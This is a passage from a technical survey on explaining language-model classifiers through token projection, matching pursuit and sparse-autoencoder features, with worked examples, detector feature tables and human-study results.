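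Corpus scoring takes far more computation than projection. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* bases its compute estimates on 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, which is the amount that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model features, uses. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so the run takes nearly 50 million times as many multiplications as one projection. The auditor has to do the run only once, though, because one layer's activations can be saved in about 26 gigabytes and reused for any number of directions.

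Because the method does not use the output vectors, it works equally well in early and late layers. Its main fault is that the activation at each position also depends on the tokens before it, so the score at a comma can reflect an insult three words earlier, and punctuation can end up at the top of the list. Rare tokens can also rank too high. A token that occurs once with a score of 9 outranks one that occurs 500 times with an average of 6, so auditors need to set a minimum count. A word that never occurs in the corpus cannot get onto the list, even if the classifier relies on it.

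Many probes are also not trained on most of the positions that a corpus run scores. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained their probes on the activation at the last token of each prompt, as they say most probing studies do. By that point the model has processed the whole prompt. A high score in the middle of a sentence may only mean that the activation there is unlike anything in the probe's training data.

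### Approximating the direction with a few tokens

Projection and corpus scoring both rank tokens one at a time, so near-duplicates can fill the list. He et al. took the direction that separates "bug" from "insect" in the output of Qwen3.5-2B and found the token vectors closest to it. Ten of the top 12 tokens were forms of "bug", such as "Bug", "BUG" and "_bug", and the other two were "insects" and a Chinese word for insect. Tokens that would point to a particular meaning, such as "debug" and "glitch", ranked just below, with about half the alignment. For "bug" against "error", the top 30 tokens were all variants or translations of the two words.

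The lists for newspaper articles had the same problem with "beijing" and "in beijing", which the lasso solved by asking what each word adds to those already chosen. Orthogonal matching pursuit does this for a direction. It approximates w by a weighted sum of at most k token vectors:

w ≈ a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₖuₖ

The auditor first scales every token vector to length 1, since long vectors would otherwise have an advantage. The remainder r starts out equal to w, and each round has three steps:

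1. Add the token whose vector has the largest product with the remainder, |uᵥ·r|.
2. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen tokens to make the squared length of w − (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) as small as possible.
3. Set r to the part of w that this sum leaves unexplained.

Suppose that a classifier of abusive messages has the direction w = (3, 2, 1) and a vocabulary of three tokens, "idiot" = (1, 0, 0), "stupid" = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "you" = (0, 0, 1). Their dot products with w are 3 for "idiot", 3.6 for "stupid" and 1 for "you". Ranking the tokens by dot product and keeping the top two would give the list "stupid, idiot".

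Matching pursuit also begins with "stupid", and gives it the coefficient 3.6. The squared length of w is 3² + 2² + 1² = 14, and this one token accounts for 3.6² = 12.96 of it, or 92.6 per cent. The remainder is

r = (3, 2, 1) − 3.6 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.12, −0.16, 1)

The products with this remainder are 0.12 for "idiot", 0 for "stupid" and 1 for "you", so the method adds "you" next. "Stupid" and "you" together account for 13.96 of 14, or 99.7 per cent. "Stupid" and "idiot" can account for at most 13 of 14, or 92.9 per cent, because neither vector has anything in the third coordinate. An auditor who sees "stupid, you" also has reason to check whether the classifier penalises messages merely for addressing someone, which "stupid, idiot" would not suggest.

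Adding "idiot" in a third round and refitting would make the approximation exact, with coefficients of 3.33 for "stupid", 0.33 for "idiot" and 1 for "you". Plain matching pursuit, which never revises earlier coefficients, would keep 3.6 for "stupid", give "idiot" only 0.12, and still leave an error. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains the difference geometrically. After each round, the remainder is orthogonal only to the latest vector in the plain version, but to all the chosen vectors in the orthogonal version.

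Each round requires one pass over the vocabulary and a small regression. For ten tokens on Ministral, this takes about 5.4 billion multiplications, fewer than the model uses to process one token of text.

Recent uses of the method suggest that some entries will make no sense. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) expresses tokens as weighted sums of eight others. For the Chinese word for "reader", the sum includes "readers" (coefficient 0.147) and "reader" (0.129), but also "retail" (0.112) and "visually" (0.107). A reviewer could not tell from the coefficients alone which entries to ignore. A classifier's direction may be harder to express in tokens than a single word's vector, which should be an easy case.

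*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) applies a version of matching pursuit to activations, using token directions from a fitted lens and no negative coefficients. Probes for which role an entity played did worse on the part of an activation that the tokens described than on a random subspace of matched size. If a classifier depends on such information, no choice of tokens is likely to describe it well. Describing a classifier would also require negative coefficients, since some tokens count against the label.

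A good approximation may also need more terms than anyone could review. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) used orthogonal matching pursuit to express the representations of images as sums of concepts, and only considered sums of 650 terms or more.

Even a very close approximation can give some texts the wrong score. In the example, the two-token approximation of the classifier's direction w is (2.88, 2.16, 1). A text with the activation (3, −4, 0) scores 9 − 8 = 1 with w but 8.64 − 8.64 = 0 with the approximation. The approximation misses only 0.3 per cent of w's squared length, but that part produces this text's entire score. An auditor therefore has to check fidelity on the scores of real texts as well as on the vector.

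### Reading the direction through a sparse autoencoder

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may describe properties such as sarcasm or the format of a test question better than token vectors do. As the first section showed, feature i adds fᵢ(x)(dᵢ·w) to the score, where fᵢ(x) is its activity and dᵢ is its direction in the dictionary. The feature's readout is the factor dᵢ·w, which is the same for every text. Given a trained SAE, an auditor can compute all the readouts in a single pass over the dictionary. The auditor can then project each important dᵢ onto the vocabulary to get tokens for it, or name the feature from examples.

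Each feature has a second vector, which the encoder uses to compute how active the feature is. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore treats a feature as a pair of vectors, one for detecting it in the residual stream and one for writing it back. The readout needs the writing vector, dᵢ, because the classifier's score depends on what the feature adds to the activation. This vector also generally gave better results than the encoder's in the comparison of token descriptions mentioned above.

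Ranking features by the size of their readouts has the same weakness as ranking words by raw weight, because a feature with a large readout contributes nothing if it is never active. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much this matters with a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using an SAE with 16,384 features. They compared the 16 features with the largest readouts to 16 chosen by also considering how active each feature was. To choose the second set, they gave every feature a multiplier between 0 and 1 and trained the multipliers to reproduce the probe's scores, with an L1 penalty to keep most of them low.

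The 16 features with the largest readouts and the 16 chosen using activity had only 3 in common. Removing the first set changed the probe's score by 16 per cent, and removing the second changed it by 40 per cent. So an auditor should rank features by their contributions across many texts, which requires running the model on a corpus.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that the list can depend on an arbitrary setting in the probe's training. They trained a logistic-regression probe with no penalty on its weights and then with three increasingly strong penalties. Every version classified 98 to 100 per cent of the training data correctly. But of the unpenalised probe's top 30 features, only about 23 were still in the top 30 under the weakest penalty, 18 under the next and 4 under the strongest. Each list may describe its own probe correctly, but it may no longer apply if an auditor retrains the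 probe with a different penalty, even if the accuracy is the same.

The activities fᵢ(x) are estimates. An SAE's encoder computes them in one pass, while methods such as matching pursuit search for the best combination step by step. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the error from using one pass is largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy, which is common in language models. The encoder can then assign activity to the wrong features even if the overall reconstruction is close.

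### Why the direction should not go through the encoder

Skipping the texts and feeding w into the encoder as if it were an activation gives a misleading list of active features. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues made one for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, by averaging the differences between Gemma 2 2B's activations on paired prompts.

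They fed this steering vector into an SAE and did the same with a vector of zeros, which contains no information. The results were nearly identical. Feature 4888, the most active, measured 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros. Feature 15603, the second most active, measured 36.3 and 35.9. The steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the constants that the encoder adds for each feature determined nearly the whole result.

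Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. Normal activations have a large component that is present regardless of the text, and the encoder's constants partly serve to cancel it. Feature 4888, for example, has a constant of 86.2 because ordinary activations point strongly away from that feature. Subtracting one activation from another removes the common component, so the constant has nothing to cancel. The same objection applies to a probe's weights, because they are not an activation either and their length depends on the penalty used in training.

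The encoder also discards negative components. Suppose a classifier of formal writing has the direction w = d₁ − d₂, where d₁ stands for legal terms and d₂ for slang. The correct coefficients are 1 and −1, but the encoder can only return zero or a positive number for slang, so it loses that half of the classifier. In the corrigibility experiment, 51.2 per cent of the features that were active on either kind of prompt were more active on the negative prompts, and the encoder cannot represent any of these features correctly.

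When the encoder drops a negative component, it can return a spurious positive one in its place. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, so its true coefficient was negative, but the encoder returned zero for it. Its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517 (cosine −0.82), so the encoder returned a positive activity for feature 3517, although that feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

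One alternative is to keep the dictionary and drop the encoder. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, searches directly for a small set of dictionary directions whose weighted sum points the same way as a given concept vector. Matching pursuit over the dᵢ would do much the same. Dropping the encoder avoids its constants, but Mayne and colleagues warn that nearly opposite features still allow more than one answer. A negative coefficient for feature 14004 and a positive one for feature 3517 describe similar vectors, but a reviewer would interpret them differently.

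Mayne and colleagues instead proposed encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results. The encoder then receives only normal activations, and the subtraction can produce negative coefficients. However, this method introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a new, small SAE on differences between activations. They pair each activation from one set of texts, such as unsafe responses, with the most similar activation from another set, and subtract one from the other. The SAE's coefficients still cannot be negative, but because it learns from differences, it can have one feature for more of a property and another for less of it. To interpret a feature, they add it to the model's activations and have a second language model describe how the responses change. The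 method suits directions that are averages of such differences. The weights of a logistic-regression probe are not such an average, so the method would describe how the probe's two classes differ, which is not necessarily what the probe uses.

### Sparse Readout Prism

He and colleagues' Sparse Readout Prism avoids activations in the training of its dictionary almost entirely. It trains an SAE on the model's output vectors, so that the vector of each token becomes a sum of shared features:

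uᵥ ≈ μ + zᵥ₁g₁ + zᵥ₂g₂ + … + zᵥₘgₘ

Here μ is the average output vector, the gᵢ are the feature directions, and at most 256 of the coefficients zᵥᵢ are nonzero for any token in the main experiments. To explain why a model prefers "bug" to "insect", the method subtracts the coefficients of "insect" from those of "bug" and multiplies each difference by gᵢ·x, the dot product of the feature direction and the activation. As in Mayne and colleagues' proposal, the encoder receives only the kind of vector it was trained on, and negative coefficients come from the subtraction.

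On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The feature contributions add up to 20.43, and the largest come from features for software defects, such as one whose top tokens are "defect" and "flaw". The nearest-token list for the same direction contains almost only spelling variants.

Across 8,009 such comparisons on six models, the median error was 10.1 per cent of the difference being explained, compared with 28.9 per cent for the best of the simpler methods, a regression on 128 neighbouring token vectors. Reconstructions were much less accurate when the two tokens were close. He and colleagues counted a reconstruction as adequate if it favoured the right token and its error was less than half the true difference. In the group with the smallest differences, 23 per cent were adequate, compared with 97 per cent in the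 group with the largest. For a classifier, the texts near the threshold would be the hardest to explain, and these are often the ones that people dispute.

The explanations also needed a median of 65 to 107 features, depending on the model, to cover 80 per cent of the total absolute contributions, so a chart of the ten largest contributions leaves out much of the calculation.

A language model drafted the names of the features from their top tokens, and one of the paper's authors checked the 99 labels in a set of figures. The author judged 85 of them readable, including some ambiguous ones. The other 14 referred to forms of tokens, such as capital letters or leading spaces. Only 66 labels were on target, with tokens relevant to the comparison and a contribution of the right sign. For instance, a feature with the top tokens "happy" and "happily" added slightly to the score for "guilty" in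 a sentence about a jury, and its name, though clear, did not help explain the prediction.

The author who did the checking knew what each figure was meant to show. He and colleagues also had a language model classify the 91 distinct features three times from their top tokens alone. The three runs agreed on 93.4 per cent of the features, and their majority classification matched the author's ratings for 81.8 per cent of the labels. This agreement supports the author's judgement of which features are readable, but the model did not see the contributions, so nobody independently checked the figure of 66.

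Training the dictionary takes 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor and is done once per model. Training with a different random seed gives different features. In a comparison of such dictionaries, up to three features from one dictionary were needed to recover 83 to 90 per cent of the top tokens of a single feature in the other, for half or more of the features. A reviewer might therefore see one entry for a property in one run and three in another.

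The method applies directly when a language model classifies by answering "True" or "False", because the decision is then a difference between two logits. To use it on a probe, one would first have to write the probe's direction as a sum of token vectors, for example with matching pursuit, which adds error. He and colleagues tested only token scores. Their results also show that a close fit to the vectors does not guarantee the same decisions. For one Gemma model, the dictionary explained 83 per cent of the variance in the output vectors, but replacing those vectors with their reconstructions kept the model's top token in only 33 per cent of cases.

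## Describing a classifier by named features from a sparse autoencoder

Translating a direction through an SAE can give weights to thousands of features, many of which have no name that a reviewer could rely on. Dugan and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier to stand in for their detector of AI-written text, using only features that a language model could describe well. This lets a reviewer read the name of every input to the new classifier. However, the published results suggest that these features only partly describe the original detector.

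### From a detector to a list

Dugan and colleagues started from the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B detector described in the first section and read its activations at layers 7, 13, 17 and 22. They took SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for this model, and trained them further on the detector's activations. Each SAE has 16,384 features, so the four layers give 65,536 in total.

A text of 500 tokens has 500 values for each feature, but the new classifier needs a single one. Dugan and colleagues kept the largest. With fᵢ(xₜ) as the activity of feature i at token t and vᵢ as its weight in the new classifier, the score is

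hᵢ = maxₜ fᵢ(xₜ)

score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + b

A feature for the word "thorough" therefore adds as much for one strong occurrence as for ten. Text length still matters, because longer texts will tend to have more active features. Gemma processes text from left to right, so a paragraph added at the end doesn't change the earlier activations, and it can raise a feature's maximum but can't lower it.

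Next, a language model described each feature in a few words, and Dugan and colleagues dropped every feature whose description scored below 0.7 in an automatic test. They divided each remaining feature by its typical size and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the results.

They set the penalty with a reader in mind, as Jia and colleagues did for their newspaper lists. They chose the most accurate setting at which 30 to 100 features contribute to a typical document's score. With the 0.7 cutoff, about 42 features contribute to the score for a typical general text and about 50 for a typical peer review.

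### Writing and scoring a description

To describe a feature, Dugan and colleagues grouped the training documents by the feature's maximum activity, with a separate group for documents in which it was never active. They drew ten documents from across these groups, cut each to about 20 tokens on either side of the token where the feature was most active, and marked the active tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, read the snippets and wrote a description of at most 20 words.

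The same model then took a test. It received the description and 50 marked snippets, and guessed which activity group each one came from. The simulation score is the Spearman rank correlation between its guesses and the true groups, which is 1 if the order is perfect and about 0 if the guesses are unrelated to the truth. For n items without ties, and with dᵢ as the difference between the two ranks of item i, it is

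ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose there are five snippets, one from each of groups 0 to 4. If the model guesses 0, 2, 1, 3, 4, two of its ranks are off by one, and the score is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If it guesses 2, 1, 0, 4, 3, the squared differences add up to 10, the score is 0.5, and the feature is dropped. In the detector for general text, 16,893 features passed the cutoff, about a quarter of the total.

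The active tokens are already marked in this test, so the model only has to judge how well they fit the description, which is easier than finding them. In an older version of the test, by Bills and colleagues, a language model had to predict a neuron's activity on every token. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of such methods. Neurons are harder to describe than SAE features, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

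Feldhus and Kopf also object that the model doing the guessing is itself opaque. A high score may mean that the description is good, or only that the model is good at spotting patterns. Here the same model wrote the descriptions and guessed from them, so it could consistently misread a phrase in a way that a human reader would not.

### Accuracy with and without the cutoff

Dugan and colleagues trained their general detector on texts from a collection called COLING, written by people and about 40 language models. They tested it on held-out texts from the same pool, on two COLING test sets with other models and kinds of text, and on RAID, a separate benchmark. Some sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific abstracts, appear in both the training and test data, so even the texts meant to be unfamiliar partly resemble the training data.

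The table gives F1 scores in per cent. "Converted" means the new classifier on features from the fine-tuned detector. "Base-model" means a classifier built the same way on Gemma before it was fine-tuned for detection, with SAEs adapted to the same texts. The last row is a linear classifier on more than 930 hand-made features, such as punctuation marks and parts of speech.

| Classifier | Same pool | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
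|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Converted, all features | 97.5 | 86.6 | 76.1 | 92.5 |
| Converted, descriptions above 0.7 | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Base-model, all features | 92.6 | 93.5 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Base-model, descriptions above 0.7 | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Hand-made features | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

With the cutoff, the converted detector's score drops by less than two points on every test set except RAID, where it rises slightly. But the SAEs need to suit the texts. When Dugan and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAEs without further training, the cutoff lowered F1 on the COLING test set from 88.9 to 80.9.

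The converted detector has a weakness that F1 does not show, and it matters when a detector's verdict can lead to an accusation. If each detector may wrongly flag 5 per cent of human texts, the original finds 74.9 per cent of the AI texts in RAID, and the converted one with the cutoff finds 64.5 per cent. The original may do better partly because it uses combinations of features, which a weighted sum cannot. Dugan and colleagues tested this with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and the results were mixed. XGBoost raised the share of AI texts found in RAID from 61.5 to 71.3 per cent with all features, but lowered it from 64.5 to 54.8 per cent with only the well-described ones.

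### What the list for peer reviews contains

Dugan and colleagues built a second set of detectors using 106,413 human reviews of machine-learning papers and matching AI-written reviews. One detector learned to recognise reviews by GPT-4o, and another learned to recognise reviews by Llama 3.1 70B. Nearly every method they trained was almost perfect, and even the hand-made features reached an F1 of at least 99.4. They took this as a sign that the data contained a superficial giveaway, so they used the feature list to look for it.

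The following entries come from converted detectors with a stricter cutoff of 0.85. A feature's contribution is the average change in score when the feature is set to zero, counted as positive if the feature pushes the score towards AI.

| Description | Trained to detect | Contribution | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more information or clarification | GPT-4o | +1.00 | 1,400 | 79,922 |
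| Double colons after bold section headings | GPT-4o | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | +0.52 | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | +0.99 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Opening square bracket in a list or string | Llama | +0.61 | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | GPT-4o | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" used for an opinion | Llama | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |
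| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | Llama | −0.75 | 45,779 | 30 |

A contribution of 0.67 nearly doubles the detector's odds that a review was written by AI. The feature that makes this contribution is active in about half of the GPT-4o reviews and almost no human ones. Dugan and colleagues had tried to keep headings from revealing who wrote a review. When a review came in several fields, they turned the field names into bold headings, for both human and AI reviews. But their headings had no colon, while GPT-4o's own headings usually did.

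The list also shows how the detector scores a single text. For a review written by Llama, the features that indicate AI authorship, including "thorough", "potential" and forms of "provide", added 3.71 to the score. The features that indicate a human author lowered it by 0.43, and the constant b lowered it by another 0.37. The total of 2.91 corresponds to a 95 per cent probability that the review was written by AI.

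Some entries need to be read together. The full list for GPT-4o has two features for "potential" from different layers, contributing 0.52 and 0.31, and a third for "potentially", contributing 0.36. A reviewer who looks only at the highest will underestimate how much this word affects the score.

### Removing one described feature at a time

If the descriptions and contributions are right, removing a described feature from a text should change the score by about that feature's contribution. Dugan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 peer reviews and 1,000 general texts, with half of each set written by humans. For each text, they picked up to 50 active features and asked Gemini to rewrite the text once for each feature, removing that feature and changing as little else as possible. They then scored the rewritten texts and compared each feature's average effect on the score with its average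 contribution.

On peer reviews, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.81, depending on the model, the SAEs and whether the cutoff was applied. On general text it was only 0.36 to 0.62. The converted detector with the 0.7 cutoff did well on both, at 0.80 and 0.62 respectively. Rewriting moved the score in the predicted direction for 99 per cent of its features on peer reviews and 73 per cent on general text.

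The results also support the simulation score as a measure of quality. Among features above the cutoff in the GPT-4o detector, the correlation was 0.78 for the lowest-scoring quarter and 0.87 for the highest-scoring quarter.

The result on general text was weaker partly because some features can hardly be removed. For example, a base-model feature for full stops and apostrophes contributed 0.374 to the score, so removing it should have lowered the score by that much. But text needs punctuation, so rewriting changed the feature's activity by only 1 per cent of its usual level, and the score rose by 0.122 because of other changes.

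Rewriting a text to change one feature also disturbs others. In the converted detector for general text, rewriting changed the target feature by 63 per cent of its usual activity and each of the other features by 27 per cent on average. With about 40 other features active, their combined changes can easily outweigh the intended one. On peer reviews, the figures were 74 and 14 per cent.

A rank correlation also shows only that features with larger contributions tended to have larger effects, not that the contributions matched the effects in size. For the word "paper" in peer reviews, the contribution and the effect were close, at 0.219 and 0.229 in the direction of a human author. For capitalised words at the start of a sentence in general text, the contribution was 0.229, but rewriting lowered the score by 1.60, seven times as much.

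Gemini's instructions included keywords and a longer explanation of each feature, which a reader of the list does not have. The scores also came from the new classifiers, so the test does not show how the original detector would have scored the rewritten texts. In a broader test, a language model used the feature list to rewrite whole AI-written documents. In most cases, this changed the verdict more often than general rewriting did, which suggests that the lists miss little of what the new classifiers use.

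### How accurate the names are

In the informal test mentioned in the first section, language models turned a selection of feature descriptions into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns for text. Dugan and colleagues then compared where each pattern matched with where the feature was active. For about half of the features, the match had an F1 of at least 99.5 per cent. For the other half, the pattern also matched places where the feature was inactive. "Academic review feedback" is much harder to turn into a search pattern than "the word thorough", so the test may provide little evidence about the vaguer names.

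Names that are too broad can make entries in a list contradict each other. In the converted detector for general text, one feature described as "the phrase such as" contributes 0.491 towards AI. Another, described as "the phrase such as used to introduce examples", contributes 1.231 towards a human author. Both descriptions scored above 0.85. The features may respond to different uses of the phrase that the descriptions don't distinguish, or they may be active on the same words and partly cancel out. A reviewer cannot tell from the list whether writing "such as" makes a text look more human to the detector.

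The "double colons" entry is probably wrong in another way. All three published examples, such as a bold heading with the word "Significance", have a single colon, and the only doubled characters are the asterisks that mark bold type. Someone searching reviews for double colons might find none. The description still scored 0.86, presumably because the marked tokens made its meaning clear enough.

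A feature's name can also fail to fit a particular text. Dugan and colleagues show the detector's calculation for a human-written review of a machine-learning paper. The features that count towards a human author include "words ending in logist or surgeon related to medical professions", which contributes 0.22, and one for experiences with restaurants and service, which contributes 0.06. The text mentions neither doctors nor restaurants. Both descriptions had passed the 0.85 cutoff, so even a feature whose description scores well can be active outside the context it describes.

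The choice of test texts can hide this kind of error. Suppose a description fits 90 of the 100 tokens on which a feature is active and 5 per cent of the tokens on which it is inactive. In a test with 100 inactive tokens, the description fits 95 tokens, and the feature is active on 90 of them. In a collection with 10,000 inactive tokens, the description fits 590 tokens, and the feature is active on only 90, or 15 per cent. Dugan and colleagues drew their test snippets from all the activity groups, so a rare feature is active far more often in the test than in ordinary text.

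*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the model that Dugan and colleagues used. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied a concept with an exact definition, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5 per cent of these features matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such features seemed to respond to a letter near the start of a token, not only to the first letter. A written rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

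The features also failed to activate on some tokens they should have covered. In one SAE, the feature for "s" was inactive on 682 tokens that begin with "s", and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an SAE's features resemble human concepts but seldom match them exactly. If so, some errors in names are unavoidable, because no short phrase describes exactly what such a feature responds to.

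*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) measures how often names fit the evidence. It names the outputs of small trainable modules added to a language model, rather than SAE features, and the final classification uses only these outputs. Two language models each proposed a name for every output, based on the phrases and examples that went with high and low values, and a third model chose between the two names.

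To check the names, they ran an automated audit three times on 300 units from classifiers of emotions, news topics and toxic comments. The auditor saw the name and the evidence but not the labels, and rated on scales of 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. By majority vote, the audits accepted 65.0 per cent of the names under strict criteria and 71.3 per cent under looser ones. For toxic comments, they accepted 62 per cent under the strict criteria, and the three audits agreed less than on the other tasks.

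Some of the rejected names would badly mislead a reviewer. A unit named "Politics" responded mostly to sports text, including phrases such as "knee" and "Manchester United". In the toxicity classifier, a unit whose name included "Anti-Muslim sentiment" responded mainly to crude sexual language, while text about identity appeared mostly among the evidence for low values. An auditor looking for bias against Muslims would have examined the wrong end of the scale. Names were also sometimes too narrow. The unit named "Cake Day Celebration", after a Reddit term for the anniversary of a user's account, also responded to general good wishes and affection.

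The 65 per cent figure may be too generous, since the auditor judged only the examples shown. Ranjbar and colleagues did not test whether each unit stayed inactive on other texts, which is where Dugan and colleagues found most of their errors.

### Converting a classifier and building a new one

The converted detector uses features from inside the original, but Dugan and colleagues trained it on the texts' true labels rather than the original's predictions. It also reads four layers directly, while the original computes its prediction only after the last layer. The converted detector, like a probe, can therefore use a feature in layer 13 that the original may not use.

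Dugan and colleagues do not report how often the converted detector and the original agree on individual texts, but their figures show a minimum level of disagreement. They tested the detectors trained on GPT-4o reviews on reviews by other models. With 5 per cent false alarms allowed, the original found 96.9 per cent of the reviews by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the converted detector with the cutoff found 73.9 per cent. So at these thresholds, at least 23 per cent of all the Claude reviews were caught by the original but missed by the converted detector. The original must have used something that the named list does not contain or weights differently.

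On reviews by GPT-4o itself, both detectors were almost perfect, so they must have almost always agreed. The list is therefore a reliable guide to the original detector's output on familiar texts, but a less reliable one on unfamiliar texts, where an audit would be most useful.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) presents ClassifSAE, a method aimed more directly at the original classifier. It trains an SAE and a small classifier together. The SAE learns to reconstruct the activation from which the language model makes its decision, usually that of the last token before the label. The small classifier learns to predict the language model's label, even when that label is wrong, from a limited subset of the SAE's features. Training them together pushes the features that matter for the decision into the subset and leaves the other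 features to represent everything else in the activation.

The SAE is trained from scratch and needs only about 10,000 to 100,000 sentences from the classification task. For a version of the language model GPT-J that sorts news into four topics, the features included one for technology companies and one for cybersecurity and spam, both more specific than the topic labels. Some features had been active on most of the texts and had largely duplicated one another, so training also limits how often any one feature can be active.

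Le Bail and colleagues also measure agreement text by text. They replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and count how often the predicted label stays the same. To measure the influence of a single feature, they set it to zero and report the effect both on all texts and on the texts where it was active. If a feature is active in 1 per cent of texts, setting it to zero could change the label in half of those texts but in only 0.5 per cent of all texts.

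In tests on four datasets and seven language models, ClassifSAE's features were sparser and more coherent than those of four other methods, and their influence on predictions was the second highest. However, the measure of coherence is the average similarity in meaning between the sentences that activate a feature. This suits features for topics, but the kind of feature that an auditor most needs to find, such as one for colons after headings, would probably score badly because the sentences would have little else in common.

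The new classifier doesn't need to match the original if it replaces it, as Dugan and colleagues propose for their detectors. The list then describes the classifier in use, but the replacement may be less accurate. Ranjbar and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy for a classifier of 28 emotions. An ordinary fine-tuned model had an average F1 of 0.523 across the emotions. The average was 0.509 when they froze a fine-tuned model and trained only the named units and a new final step, and 0.459 when they trained everything together from the start.

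A developer replacing the old detector does not have to use its features. The base-model classifier generalises much better than the original, with an F1 of 92.2 against 75.2 on the COLING test set. But because it performs so differently, it is useless as an audit of the original. With 5 per cent false alarms allowed, the base-model classifier with the cutoff finds 89.2 per cent of the AI texts in that set and the original finds 53.2 per cent, so they classify at least 36 per cent of those texts differently.

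Their lists differ accordingly. In the converted detector, the strongest features for AI authorship in general text are the words "the" and "on" and the physical actions of fictional characters. In the base-model classifier, the strongest is the kind of phrase a chatbot uses to decline a personal question, such as "As an AI language model". With unadapted SAEs, the top features include HTML code and software-licence notices. A reviewer who mistook one of these base-model lists for a description of the original detector could investigate licence notices that have no effect on its classifications.

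## How well people judge a classifier from a list

Studies of how well people read feature lists have used several kinds of task, and the results depend heavily on the task. In the hotel-review study described earlier, for example, a classifier's weights seemed to help people more with editing reviews than with predicting labels.

### Predicting labels and editing texts

Arora and colleagues gave 173 online workers a 90-minute session with one of two classifiers of hotel reviews, a linear word-count classifier or a version of BERT. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review following every two training reviews. For each review, they first guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to rewrite the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label, watching the confidence change as they edited.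 They could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not change what the guest had experienced at the hotel.

During training, the groups saw different explanations, and control groups saw none. For the linear classifier, the other group saw words highlighted according to their weights. For BERT, the highlights came from LIME, integrated gradients (a method that follows how the output changes as the input moves from a neutral starting point to the actual text), or the weights of the linear student model that imitated BERT. One more group saw the student's highlights along with its 20 strongest words for each class, 40 in total. No group saw explanations on the test reviews.

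The table gives average results in per cent, with reductions in confidence in percentage points. The figures for guesses cover both phases, because participants always guessed before they saw an explanation.

| Classifier | Explanation in training | Correct guesses | Labels flipped, training | Labels flipped, test | Confidence lowered, training | Confidence lowered, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
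| Linear | None | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Student's weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT | Student's weights and 40-word list | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

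No explanation clearly improved participants' guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. This negative result is stronger than it may seem because participants made about 7.5 edits per review, and so saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts.

The linear classifier's weights helped people a lot while they could see them. The gain on test reviews is less certain. Arora and colleagues describe it as significant at the 5 per cent level, but their table of effects marks it as significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points.

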